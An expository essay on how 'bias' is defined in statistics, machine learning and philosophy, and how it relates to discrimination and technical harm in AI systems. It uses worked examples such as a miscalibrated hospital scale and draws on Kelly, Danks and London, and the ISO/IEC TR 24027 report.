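# How statistical bias, discrimination and technical harm relate in AI systems

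## What do "bias", "discrimination" and "harm" mean when people speak of AI systems?

Writers on artificial intelligence usually call a system "biased" when its results lean in some direction. Statisticians use "bias" for an estimate that is too high or too low on average, engineers for one of the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and journalists, most often, for software that treats women or members of an ethnic minority worse than other people. The last sense became prominent after 2016, when the American news organisation ProPublica reported that software US courts used to predict reoffending was biased against Black people. Twenty years earlier, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's paper *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) had distinguished the neutral bias of statistics from "bias of moral import", by which they meant unfair discrimination, as the philosopher Catherine Stinson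 recounts in *Fuck the Algorithm* (2022).

In practice, people have not kept these terms separate. Stinson describes quarrels between AI researchers and their critics in which each side means something different by the same words. People also call it bias when a machine hurts people through a plain fault, even if it treats no group worse than another.

### A scale that reads 2 kg heavy

Take an invented case. A hospital has a scale that shows 2 kg too much for whoever stands on it, and a drug whose dose is 5 mg per kilogram of body weight. Nurses copy the reading into a program that multiplies it by five, so every patient gets 10 mg too much. A child of 10 kg should get 50 mg and gets 60, which is 20% too much. An adult of 80 kg should get 400 mg and gets 410, an excess of 2.5%. The scale is off by the same amount for everybody, and neither the scale nor the program refers to any group of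 people. The danger is still very unequal, because 10 mg matters more in a small body. (Some drugs are harmless at 20% over the right dose. Suppose this one isn't.)

Now suppose a software update corrects the scale's reading for men but leaves it 2 kg too heavy for women. A 60 kg man gets the correct 300 mg, while a 60 kg woman still gets 310 mg. If half the patients are women, the average error falls from 2 kg to 1 kg, and half as many people get a wrong dose. But whether the dose is right now depends on the patient's sex, so women can complain, as they could not before, that the hospital doses them less safely than it doses men.

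### Statistical bias

An estimator is any procedure that turns data into a guess at an unknown quantity. Write $\theta$ for the true value and $\hat\theta$ for the estimate. The statistical bias of the procedure is

$$\text{Bias}(\hat\theta) = E(\hat\theta) - \theta$$

where $E$ stands for the average over all the data the procedure might have received. The first scale has a bias of +2 kg. Since the definition is about an average, bias belongs to the procedure, and one bad result does not establish it. Stinson uses "estimator bias" more loosely, for the gap between one sample and the population: if people in a sample average 210 cm and people in the population average 170 cm, Stinson puts the bias at 40 cm. By the formula above, those 40 cm are an error, and how much of the error is bias depends on what would happen if someone drew many samples in the same way.

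Bias in this sense can come from a formula alone. The simplest way to estimate how widely a set of $n$ measurements spreads is to average their squared distances from their own mean. If the measurements are independent, this gives on average only $(n-1)/n$ of the true value, or half for two measurements. Statisticians remove the bias by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$.

An unbiased procedure can still be a poor one. Suppose the first scale's readings also scatter a little around their average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg, and that a rival scale is right on average but scatters with a standard deviation of 3 kg. The usual yardstick for comparing them is the mean squared error, the average of the squared distance between estimate and truth. To see what goes into it, split the error into two parts:

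$$\hat\theta - \theta = \big(\hat\theta - E(\hat\theta)\big) + \big(E(\hat\theta) - \theta\big)$$

The first part is the scatter of this estimate around the procedure's own average, and the second is the bias. Squaring the sum produces the two squares and a cross term, and the cross term averages to zero because the scatter does. What remains is

$$E\big[(\hat\theta-\theta)^2\big] = \text{Bias}(\hat\theta)^2 + \text{Var}(\hat\theta)$$

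with $\text{Var}$, the variance, for the average squared scatter. The heavy scale scores $2^2 + 0.5^2 = 4.25$ and the unbiased one $0 + 3^2 = 9$. The biased scale is the better instrument of the two by this measure, even before anybody thinks of subtracting 2 kg.

A machine-learning model predicts outcomes, and outcomes add a third source of error. Suppose the outcome $y$ equals some true function $f(x)$ of the known facts $x$, plus random noise that averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$. If $\hat f$ is the function that the model has learned, the expected squared error on a new case is

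$$E\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \big(E[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\big)^2 + \text{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big) + \sigma^2$$

The average here is over the noise and the different training sets the model might have learned from. The last term is the irreducible noise. For example, two patients with identical records may respond differently to the same drug, and no model that uses only the records can predict both responses.

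The formula explains why practitioners sometimes add bias deliberately. A clinic that has treated three patients with a rare drug may estimate its success rate better by pulling its own figure towards the national average. The result is biased if the clinic differs from the rest of the country, but it varies much less. Textbooks tend to present this trade-off as a general rule. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (Neal et al., 2018) quotes several, including Christopher Bishop's, in which flexible models have low bias and high variance and rigid ones have the reverse. The rule holds for some kinds of model, but Neal's thesis *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) reports that bias and variance can both fall as a neural network gets wider, and recommends that textbooks stop presenting the trade-off as universal.

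### How bias gets into data

Sampling bias, which Stinson calls selection bias, arises when some members of a population are more likely than others to end up in the data. Stinson gives the example of a height survey whose sign-up sheet hangs near the top of a bulletin board, where tall people can reach it more easily. Recruiting more people from the same sheet makes the estimate of average height more precise but leaves it wrong. A documented case is Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected bumps during car journeys to help a city decide which roads to repair. Smartphones were more common in wealthier neighbourhoods, so those neighbourhoods sent a disproportionate share of the reports.

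Measurement bias arises when an instrument is systematically off, like the hospital scale. Stinson gives the real example of blood oxygen monitors that manufacturers calibrated for lighter skin. They are less accurate on dark skin and often miss clinically important oxygen levels. This kind of bias can occur even when the data include a reading for everyone.

To explain label bias, we need to distinguish the target, which is what a model is supposed to predict, from the label, which is the recorded value people use to train and test it. *Linear Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses the two words as synonyms. This causes no problem in its example, which predicts the sale price of a house from its floor area and age, because the recorded price is the target. In criminal justice, the two can differ. The target may be whether someone commits a crime, while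 the label is whether a court convicted that person. Police choose whom to stop and search, and judges choose whose testimony to believe, so the label is systematically wrong for offenders whom the police tend to overlook and for innocent people whom courts tend to disbelieve. Stinson classifies this case as a subtle form of selection bias, because the people convicted are not a random selection of those who commit crimes. Both descriptions are right, and which fits better depends on whether one is asking who is in the data or what the data record about them.

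### Errors of a model that sorts people

Many AI systems sort people into those who probably have some property and those who probably do not. A few rates describe how well they do it. Imagine a model that screens 1,000 hospital patients for an infection, with these results:

| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

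The target is infection, and the label might be a laboratory test result. The base rate is the share of a group that has the property, here 100 of 1,000 patients, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the property whom the model flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the property whom the model misses, here 20 of 100, or 20%.

People easily confuse the false positive rate with the chance that a flag is wrong. In the table, the false positive rate is only 10%, meaning that 10% of healthy patients are flagged, but those 90 people make up 53% of the 170 flagged patients. When the property is rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than true ones.

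Calibration applies to models that give each person a score instead of a yes or no. A model is calibrated if, among people with the same score, the predicted share turns out to have the property: of 100 patients with a score of 30%, about 30 are infected. Calibration alone does not make a model useful. One that gave all 1,000 patients a score of 10% would be perfectly calibrated, and a doctor could do nothing with it. (Researchers also compute these rates separately for men and women, or for other groups, and call the comparison a fairness measure.)

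### Two technical uses that carry no blame

In the house-price example the model is

$$\text{price} = w_1 \cdot \text{area} + w_2 \cdot \text{age} + b$$

and the constant $b$ is its bias, or bias term. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ fix how much each square metre and each year changes the price, and $b$ fixes where the prediction starts when both are zero. Without it the model would have to predict a price of zero at that point, which would spoil its fit for ordinary houses as well. An artificial neuron works in the same way: it adds up its weighted inputs, adds a constant, and passes the sum on through a further function. Lindloff and Siegert (2025), in *Defining bias in AI-systems*, trace this use of the word to ADALINE, an early neural network that Bernard Widrow built in 1960. The term shares a name with statistical bias and little else. It can even remove it. If a program learns to correct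 the first hospital scale from a set of known weights, it will arrive at "reading plus $b$" with $b = -2$, and this bias term of −2 cancels a statistical bias of +2.

Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lead a learning system to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. Tom Mitchell gave the standard account in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. As Gordon and desJardins recount in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (1995), he counted as bias every basis on which a learner prefers one generalisation to another, apart from agreement with the examples themselves.

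Mitchell argues that a learner without any such basis cannot generalise at all. Suppose, for example, that a clinic wants a rule for diagnosing an illness from the presence or absence of fever, cough and rash. These signs can combine in eight ways, and doctors have recorded the correct diagnosis for six of them. A rule assigns "ill" or "healthy" to each of the eight combinations, so there are 256 possible rules. Four of these agree with all six recorded diagnoses. On each of the two unseen combinations, two of the four rules give "ill" and two give "healthy", so the data provide no reason to prefer either diagnosis. More records would help only if they covered the unseen combinations, and then there would be nothing left to generalise to.

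So the learner needs a preference that does not come from the records. The best-known is a preference for simple rules. If every patient with a fever so far has been ill and every patient without one healthy, a learner with this preference picks the rule that uses fever alone. No preference suits every task. David Wolpert showed in 1996 that, averaged over all the possible ways data could arise, every classification method makes the same share of errors on unseen cases. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, count such preferences, known as inductive bias, among the kinds of bias that often cause no inaccuracy or unfairness. But a preference that fits its task badly can produce statistical bias. A model that can only draw straight lines, for example, will keep missing a curved relationship however much data it gets.

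### Discrimination

"Discriminate" also has a harmless sense, which is to tell things apart. Lindloff and Siegert give the example of a program that discriminates between cucumbers and apples by shape and colour, which nobody has reason to object to. The discrimination that people protest against is treatment or effects that disadvantage people and are connected with their membership of a social group. Philosophers disagree about what exactly makes it wrong.

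Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition is wider in that it also covers individuals who belong to no particular group. For them, a system discriminates unfairly if it denies someone an opportunity or a good, or assigns them an undesirable outcome, "on grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate". This would include a program rejecting an applicant because of a smudge on a scanned form. In ordinary legal usage, that rejection would perhaps be unfair, but it would not be discrimination.

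A protected characteristic is a trait on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Sex, ethnic origin, religion and disability are common examples, though the list varies from country to country. Direct discrimination is worse treatment because of such a characteristic, as when an employer rejects an applicant for being a woman. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. An employer who requires desk clerks to be 180 cm tall never mentions sex and still excludes most women, for no reason to do with the job. (The legal tests for both are more exacting than these one-line versions.)

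Rules often affect a group through a proxy, a variable that stands in for another one with which it is correlated. Stinson works through the example of surnames. In US census data from 2000, 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a last name beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of those who identified as white. At these rates, a town with 1,000 residents from the first group and 9,000 from the second would have about 68 people from each with such a name. The first group would make up a tenth of the town but half of the people at the end of an alphabetical queue. A surname's initial is a poor guide to any one person's ethnic origin, but a rule based on it would still affect a much larger share of one group than of the other.

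In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order, then hired teachers too slowly to staff all the classes. Children whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for school to begin. Stinson compares this with an examination hall for the last part of the alphabet, where all but one of about 80 students whose names began with Z were Asian. The sorting was much the same, but the hall had the same light, desks and paper as the others, so sitting there disadvantaged no one.

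### Harm, wrong and technical distortion

A harm sets back someone's interests, such as their health, money, liberty or a place at university, while a wrong violates what they are owed. The two often coincide, but each can occur alone. A patient who has an unforeseeable allergic reaction to a correctly prescribed drug is harmed but not wronged. A nurse who reads a neighbour's medical file out of curiosity and never mentions it to anyone wrongs the neighbour but may do no harm. In Stinson's example from recommendation software, someone watches one season of a drag competition, and the service fills their screen with LGBTQ titles otherwise unrelated to their viewing. Stinson holds that this wrongs the viewer even if they like some of the suggestions, because it rests on a stereotype. Readers who think a welcome guess wrongs nobody will disagree, but their objection also relies on the distinction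 between harm and wrong.

Technical distortion is a systematic departure of a system's working from its purpose, whoever bears the result. Statistical bias in an instrument is one form of it. There are forms that involve no estimate, for instance an alarm that always sounds ten minutes late. Nor does the cause have to be systematic for the distortion to be. *Linear Regression* places twenty points exactly on the line $y = 2x$, changes a single label to 10,000, as a typing error might, and fits a line through the origin by minimising squared error. The slope comes out at 22.88 instead of 2. One slip at one point has made the model wrong by a factor of more than eleven at every other point. (Minimising the absolute error instead of the squared error brings the slope back to 2.00.)

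Technical harm is harm to people caused by a technical distortion, whether or not the harm falls on a particular group. The overdoses from both versions of the hospital scale are technical harm if they make patients ill.

Whether a system is distorted depends on its purpose, which can be unclear. A scale's purpose is obvious, and anyone can check a reading against a known weight. The purpose was less clear when the UK cancelled its final school examinations in 2020 because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had given. The adjusted grades were supposed to be in line with the results of earlier years, but also to reflect what each student had achieved. According to Stinson, the model tied students so closely to their school's past results that it could not predict the top grade, A*, for anyone at a school that had never had an A* student. This served the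 first aim but defeated the second, so whether the model was distorted depends on which aim one takes as its purpose.

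## Is there one concept of bias behind the many uses of the word?

People call a scale biased if it reads 2 kg heavy, a learning program if it prefers simple rules, and an employer if it never hires women. Several philosophers have looked for something these uses share. They disagree about how much a definition should cover, and about whether calling something biased is itself a criticism.

### Deviation from a standard

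*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) gives the widest definition of bias, as any deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical, moral, legal, social or psychological, and something can meet one standard while deviating from another. In their example, women make up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists in the United States. Danks and London call this a statistical bias because both figures are far from women's share of the population. Their use of the term is looser than a statistician's, since the share of women among engineers is not an estimate of anything. Whether either figure is also a moral bias depends on what the right share would be and how the gap came about, which the percentages alone don't show.

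They go on to list five ways in which an algorithm can come to be biased:

| Source of bias | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data differ from the setting in which the system will work | A self-driving car meant for the whole United States learns only from traffic in Pittsburgh |
| Focus | The algorithm uses information it should not use, or leaves out information that would help | A model receives a variable that the law forbids for that kind of decision |
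| Processing | The algorithm itself departs from a neutral treatment of its data | An autonomous weapon refuses to fire near a protected historical site |
| Transfer | Someone uses the system outside the setting its makers had in mind | The American car drives in Britain, where traffic keeps to the left |
| Interpretation | A person or another program misreads the output | An analyst takes a regression coefficient for the strength of a cause |

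The weapon is in the table because Danks and London do not think every bias is bad. Its software departs from what a neutral algorithm would do, and it does so to respect a moral norm.

They also argue that developers can use one bias to offset another. In an invented example, half the adults in a town are under 40 and half are older. A new tram line is backed by 30% of the younger half and 60% of the older half, so 45% of the town supports it. But older people answer a poll about it twice as often, which makes them two thirds of the sample and raises the result to 50%. If the pollster counts every younger person's answer twice, the result returns to 45%. Double counting departs from treating all answers equally, but here it cancels the departure in the sample. This works only because the pollster knows how the sample is skewed. The same correction would give 40% if the sample were already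 balanced.

Danks and London also describe a different kind of offsetting, in which the two biases belong to different standards. Suppose a health system wants an algorithm to help allocate care, and the present allocation is unjust. The developers might deliberately train the algorithm on data showing the distribution they think there should be. The two biases would not cancel to give an accurate result, as they did in the poll. The algorithm would describe the present less accurately, and the developers would accept this so that it does not help preserve an injustice.

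Sometimes no available system is unbiased by every standard. An employer who wants to predict job performance may find that sex is correlated with a trait that is legitimate to consider but hard to measure. Using sex as a proxy appears to violate a moral norm, but leaving it out makes the predictions worse. Danks and London say they have no fixed answer to this, and conclude that calling an algorithm biased is uninformative until someone specifies which standard it departs from, by how much, and whether the departure is objectionable all things considered.

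That advice is sound, but the definition behind it is too broad. Waters and Honenberger object that any crime would count as a bias, because it deviates from the standard of legal behaviour, and so would the performance of an athlete who fails to make a team. Danks and London could accept these odd results, since their practical advice does not depend on exactly what counts as bias. But the objection is serious for anyone who wants to distinguish bias from other failures, because the definition would also classify a program that crashes as biased.

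### Norms and symmetry

A police officer who invents speeding offences for anyone who drives past commits a crime, but most people would not call the officer biased. They would if the officer did this only to immigrants. In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly tries to explain the difference. He argues that bias typically involves a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. "Systematic" excludes random slips, and "genuine" excludes standards that have no real authority. On this account, the 7.8% share of women among aerospace engineers would count as a bias only if it departed from a genuine norm, such as equal opportunity.

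One attraction of this account is that it explains why people quarrel so much about who is biased. Johnson (2024) credits it with this in *Varieties of Bias*, although she defends a rival theory. If two people hold different norms, each will see the other as departing from the correct norm and will find, on self-examination, that their own views fit the norms they hold. This would account for what psychologists call the bias blind spot, the tendency to think oneself less biased than other people.

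But a systematic departure is not always a bias. Johnson's example is someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle". Kelly discusses similar cases, including a person who makes the same mistake in every long division, and responds first that the theory is an explication, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a messy everyday notion with a sharper one that may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases. Kelly also says that the clearest cases of bias break norms that demand symmetry, which is roughly the requirement to treat like cases alike. The officer who picks out immigrants breaks such a norm, while the person who says "girdle" does not.

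People are not always obliged to treat others symmetrically. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) describes a woman at a swimming pool who deliberates with perfect impartiality although she has a special obligation to one of the children. Most people would think her callous. If she were the lifeguard, hired to protect all the swimmers equally, they would find the same choice tragic but would not accuse her of indifference. Her role determines which symmetry she has to respect, and the definition of bias does not specify it.

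### Can something be biased without being at fault?

Kelly distinguishes a pejorative sense of "bias" from a non-pejorative one. Calling something biased is a criticism when it is a referee but not when it is a coin. Antony (2022) explains that one can bias a coin by bending it into a slightly concave shape, so that it lands more often with the concave side up. The bend breaks a symmetry between heads and tails, which is a problem only if someone tries to use the coin to settle a bet.

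In *Comments on Kelly* (2025), the philosopher Selim Berker argues that this distinction fails in two places where Kelly's book relies on it. The first is Kelly's defence of the central account against apparent counterexamples. The second is his answer to the sceptic who doubts that we can know there is an external world, where he concedes that we are biased against the sceptic's hypotheses but holds that we can still know they are false. Berker also argues that we should be suspicious of the idea that "bias" has a non-pejorative sense at all. Kelly's reply in the same issue of *Philosophical Studies*, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), offers a view of what non-pejorative biases are and rejects the suggestion that everyone who uses the word without evaluating anything is misusing it.

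Kelly seems to be right, at least about how the word is used. Statisticians routinely call an estimator biased, sometimes while recommending it, and it would be strange to tell a whole discipline that it misuses its own term. Someone with Berker's suspicion could answer that the statistical term is a separate word with the same spelling, much like the "bias" that engineers add inside an artificial neuron. But then no single concept would lie behind all the uses. "Bias" would name one evaluative concept and, separately, several technical ones, and finding statistical bias in a model would not by itself be a reason to think the model biased in the sense that people protest against.

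The pejorative sense is also complicated. In the lecture *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, Kelly argues that rationality can require a person to be biased in the pejorative sense, so that they could avoid the bias only by being irrational. He also argues that people can count as biased because of their social environment even if all their thought processes work perfectly. If he is right, the same may be true of a program that learns flawlessly from the records of an unjust society.

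Johnson's rival theory treats bias as a neutral concept. She and Antony define bias by its function. Evidence usually fits several conclusions, and a bias is whatever systematically guides a thinker or a machine to one of them. The human visual system, for example, receives a flat image that many scenes could have produced, and it settles on one by assuming that light comes from above. Inductive bias solves the same problem for a learning program. Johnson extends the idea to three imagined evaluators who reject a woman's application to study mathematics. One has written books about women's supposed lack of talent for logic, another sincerely believes in equality but finds that she "just seems" unsuitable, and the third is a program that has learned from the records of past students. They work in very different ways, but all three go from the fact that she is a woman to the conclusion that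 she is unsuitable.

The theory explains well how a useful assumption and a harmful stereotype can be the same kind of thing, but it fits other cases badly. Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* that many clear examples of bias have little to do with evidence that leaves several conclusions open. A judge who acquits a friend against overwhelming proof is clearly biased, even though the evidence supports only one conclusion. The hospital scale also fits badly, because its extra 2 kg plays no part in choosing between competing hypotheses about a patient's weight.

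### Which symmetry does a faulty machine break?

Waters and Honenberger apply Kelly's idea of symmetry to AI. They define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard" and leave open whether a given violation is good or bad. They compare the word to "transfer of property", which covers gifts and purchases as well as embezzlement. When a bias is unacceptable, it is almost always for one of three reasons.

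A bias may make a system represent something wrongly. The paper's example is a transcription program, first built for courts, that often mistranscribes ordinary words as legal terms. A bias may also lead to an unfair distribution of resources or attention between people. Or it may depart from an ideal of how the process ought to run, as when nurses come to trust a diagnostic machine more than the evidence for its reliability warrants. The paper acknowledges that none of these criteria can be applied mechanically. For instance, some error can be worth accepting for other benefits.

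The same bias can be objectionable on more than one of these grounds. Imagine a model of consumer preferences whose training data badly misrepresent women's behaviour. The model's picture of women is wrong, which is an error of representation, and the model is also unfair because it serves men more accurately. These are separate faults. Suppose the model predicts 90% of men's purchases correctly and 70% of women's. A developer could remove the inequality by making the model worse for men until it reached 70% for them too, but the model would then make more errors. In another of their examples, which combines unfairness with a broken procedure, a food charity has promised to rank applications by severity of need and then by distance, but puts applications from certain places at the bottom of the list however urgent they are.

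The hospital scale is a hard case for the symmetry definition, because it adds 2 kg to everyone and so breaks no symmetry between patients. In a November 2024 preprint, Waters and Honenberger treated inaccuracy as a broken symmetry between a model and the thing it represents. On that interpretation the scale is biased, because its readings do not match the patients' weights. But if a mismatch between how things are and how they should be is enough for an asymmetry, then a theft is an asymmetry between the thief's conduct and the law, and the objection about crimes applies to this definition too. A narrower interpretation avoids the problem by looking for symmetry in an instrument's errors. An unbiased instrument reads too high and too low to the same extent on average, while the hospital scale always reads too high. The scale therefore breaks a symmetry, and theft still does not count as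 bias.

Under the narrower reading, a check for bias can miss technical faults. The scale errs more in one direction than the other, and comparing two groups of people will not reveal that. In one of the authors' examples, a model that predicts the risk of prostate cancer has a higher false positive rate for male patients than for female ones, which they class as an acceptable bias that needs no action. They are right that the comparison with women is no cause for complaint, since women have no prostate. But the men's false positive rate might still be so high that many healthy men would go through needless examinations, and that would require action whatever the rate for women.

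### When "biased" already means unjust

Many writers on AI define bias as something unjust. *Bias by Design?* (2025), a paper on AI in healthcare, collects current definitions, including "systematic and unfair favoritism or prejudice" and effects that benefit some groups more than others without a justified reason. Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, which requires unfair discrimination, is similar. On this view, one cannot establish that a system is biased without also judging it to be unfair.

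Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, describe a hypothetical model that prioritises older adults and young children for flu shots because flu is more dangerous to them. Ghosh and Wilson would say that the model has an age bias and that the bias is a good one. Someone who uses the moralised definition would say that it has no bias, since the unequal treatment is justified. Both sides agree about who should get the vaccine and why, and disagree only about the word "bias". Lindloff and Siegert would settle the disagreement by keeping "bias" neutral and using "discrimination" for the objectionable cases.

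Elizabeth Edenberg and Alexandra Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, accept that it helps to specify where a bias arises and whom it affects, but they oppose Danks and London's use of "bias" as a neutral umbrella term. Edenberg and Wood argue that members of the public who demand an end to algorithmic bias usually mean an end to racism, sexism and other old forms of prejudice. If bias is any deviation from a standard, it can never be eliminated, and a company that would rather change nothing can treat the demand as a technical misunderstanding, as if people were asking for "round squares".

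Edenberg and Wood's main example is Lensa, a photo app made by Prisma Labs. In 2022 Lensa introduced "magic avatars", portraits that an image generator made from users' photographs of themselves. One reporter, an Asian woman, got topless and sexualised pictures of herself, while her male colleagues appeared as astronauts and warriors. Other users complained that the app had lightened their skin. Prisma Labs made adult content harder to generate and explained on its website that the underlying model, Stable Diffusion, had learned from unfiltered internet content and reflected the biases that humans put into their images. Edenberg and Wood reply that someone deliberately chose to train the model on unfiltered content, and that the result was foreseeable.

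This is a convincing example of a company deflecting blame, but it does not quite show that the company did so by using a neutral definition. Prisma Labs wrote of "societal biases", which is hardly neutral language, and its excuse rested on where the bias came from. A list of sources like Danks and London's can invite such excuses, because blaming the data can seem to settle the matter. But the same list can also be used against the company, since if the training data are the source, the next question is who chose them. The case therefore supports a warning about how developers use explanations of bias, and gives weaker support to the claim that neutral terminology is to blame.

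Edenberg and Wood acknowledge that designers who talk about justice and equity instead of bias may end up in the same disputes about definitions and measures, and that developers could use those disputes, too, as an excuse for doing nothing.

### What researchers mean when they write "bias"

*Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey by Blodgett and colleagues that later critics of the field often cite, covers 146 papers on bias in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Blodgett and colleagues found that the papers' motivations were often vague and inconsistent, and that the proposed techniques for measuring or reducing bias were poorly matched to those motivations. They regard the analysis of bias as inherently normative, meaning that it requires judgements about what is good or bad and for whom, and they asked researchers to spell those judgements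 out.

Five years later Ghosh and Wilson looked at whether researchers had done so. They searched ten years of papers from the field's main conferences and publishers, screened 727 abstracts and read 189 papers in full. Of these, 155 (82%) gave no working definition of bias: 61 offered examples instead, and 94 treated bias purely as a quantity to calculate. The other 34 defined the term in words, and three of those explicitly referred to the 2020 advice. It is hard to tell from the review how far practice has changed since 2020, because it puts the number of recent papers without a definition at 94 of 155 in one place and 74 of 136 in another.

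Ghosh and Wilson's sample is also limited to research on biases that concern human identity or opinion. They excluded papers on, for example, position bias, where a model's answer depends on the order of the options. Their review is therefore good evidence that researchers who study social bias seldom define it, but it cannot show how often AI researchers use "bias" for something unrelated to social groups.

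In a newer and much larger review, *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) gathered 6,520 articles published since 2000 that mention bias in connection with AI. They used a program to find words that tend to occur together in the abstracts, and sorted the results into 18 topics. These included five topics on algorithms, six on particular applications, four on data, and three on social and ethical issues. Some researchers treated bias as a statistical setting to adjust, not as a problem. Because the method groups papers by vocabulary, it cannot show whether two authors who both write "biased data" mean the same thing. The three social and ethical topics also need not account for a sixth of the papers. Still, the spread of topics makes it hard to believe that researchers share one working concept of bias.

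### Choosing the norm

Papers that define bias only by a formula also rely on a norm, usually without stating it. One paper that Ghosh and Wilson quote measures gender bias in a set of retrieved images as the difference between the number of men and the number of women, divided by the size of the set. Suppose that 90% of a country's nurses are women, and that two search engines each return 100 pictures for "nurse". One shows 90 women and 10 men, and scores (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8. The other shows 50 of each and scores zero, so it is unbiased by this measure. Compared with the country's actual nurses, though, the first engine is exactly right and the second shows a share of women that is 40 percentage points too low.

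A unified account helps here because people who disagree about these engines can agree that each one breaks one symmetry and respects another, without accusing each other of misusing the word "bias". They can also agree that a score of 0.8 means little until someone names the standard. But the account does not settle which standard to apply. Kelly's definition requires the norm to be genuine, and the two sides disagree about whether image searches ought to mirror the workforce or show men and women equally often. The answer may depend on the use. Someone writing a report on the labour market needs pictures that match the workforce, while a school careers office might have good reason to prefer the even split.

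The choice of norm also determines which faults a test detects. A scale that reads 2 kg too heavy for everyone will pass if a hospital tests it only against the norm of equal treatment, by comparing the errors for men and women.

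## Is bias a state of a system or something it does?

A technician can discover that the hospital scale reads 2 kg too heavy by opening it and finding a bent spring, or by putting a known weight on it. People disagree about whether "bias" in an AI system should refer to a state of the system, like the bent spring, or to what the system does, like the wrong readings. The choice matters because searching a model's training data and inner workings for bias may give a different answer from examining its decisions.

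### A standard that puts bias inside the system

In their technical report TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), the international standards bodies ISO and IEC use "bias" for the inputs and building blocks of an AI system and "unfairness" for the system's possible effects on society.

The ISO/IEC definition of bias does not fit this division well. It describes bias as a "systematic difference in treatment" of some objects, people or groups compared with others, and treating someone is something a system does. A note extends "treatment" to any kind of action, including perception, representation, prediction and decision. With that note, a component can treat things differently before the system as a whole has done anything to anyone. But the note also includes decisions, and the examples of harmful bias include hiring systems that favour one gender and voice assistants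 that fail to recognise people with speech impairments. These are descriptions of what a finished system does to people, which should be called "unfairness" under ISO/IEC's own rule.

The division works better for a self-driving car whose image software systematically mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants. ISO/IEC call this a statistical bias with a neutral effect, as long as the car avoids both kinds of obstacle equally. If a city used the same software to direct fire crews to the nearest hydrant, some crews would arrive at a mailbox. The software itself would be unchanged, so anyone who thinks it had this fault all along needs a word for the fault that applies whatever its effects are.

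ISO/IEC also describe a policy that rejects every job candidate. The policy is unbiased by their definition because it treats everyone the same, but qualified candidates would consider it unfair. ISO/IEC point out that a program that sorts things into classes cannot work without bias in their sense, since it could treat all subgroups equally only by giving everything the same label, as the rejection policy does. Developers therefore cannot sensibly aim for the absence of bias on this definition, and ISO/IEC ask them to deal only with "unwanted" bias. Someone still has to decide which biases are unwanted, and that usually means looking at their effects.

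The hospital scale also falls outside the general definition, because it adds 2 kg to every reading and so treats all patients the same. ISO/IEC cover such cases with a separate entry for statistical bias, defined as a consistent numerical offset from the true value.

### Bias as an unfair outcome

In 1996, Friedman and Nissenbaum defined a computer system as biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain individuals or groups in favour of others. Under this definition, a systematic error without an unfair outcome, such as a car confusing mailboxes with hydrants, does not count as bias. Neither does an unfair outcome that happens once by accident.

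"Bias in Computer Systems" defines bias by its outcomes but sorts it by its source. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the people who build the system, and usually exists before the system does. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology, such as a screen too small to show all the options or a faulty random number generator. Emergent bias appears when people use the system, often because they differ from the users the designers expected, as when a system gives written instructions to people who cannot read.

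Stinson tests this scheme on Street Bump, an app that reported damaged roads mainly from wealthier neighbourhoods because more people there had smartphones. One could call the bias preexisting, since phones were unequally distributed before anyone wrote the app, technical, because the app needs hardware that only some phones have, or emergent, because the designers had the wrong users in mind. Stinson finds it hard to say which is right. All three seem to me true of the case as described, which suggests that the categories name contributing causes and that a single case can have several. This isn't a serious objection to the categories, but it makes them a poor guide to what needs repair.

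Stinson proposes separating the question of where bias sits in a system from the question of who, if anyone, is responsible for it, because the word "source" can refer to either. Bias can sit in the choice of problem, the data collection, the algorithm's design, the building of the model or its use. The people involved may have acted deliberately, as politicians do when they redraw election districts to weaken some voters' influence. They may also have been reckless, meaning they knew of an unreasonable risk, or negligent, meaning they should have known of it but did not, or they may have made an honest mistake. Finding that a dataset is skewed does not establish which of these applies to the people who collected it.

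Organisations can exploit the confusion between where a fault lies and who is answerable for it. When Stanford Hospital distributed its first COVID-19 vaccines, its list left out junior doctors who worked directly with infected patients and included senior staff who saw no patients. According to Stinson, the hospital's trustees blamed "the algorithm". At best, the trustees identified where the fault was, but people had asked who was answerable for it.

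Stinson's search for the location of bias starts from an outcome that someone has already found objectionable. The philosopher Lieke Asma, in *The Nature of Bias in Decision-Making*, thinks this order is important. Psychologists and AI researchers usually treat bias as a hidden cause of bad results, and Asma objects that people recognise bias in the results first. Asma is right about how people discover bias, but this does not show that the results are the bias, just as noticing a fever first does not show that the fever is the infection.

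### Can an algorithm itself be biased?

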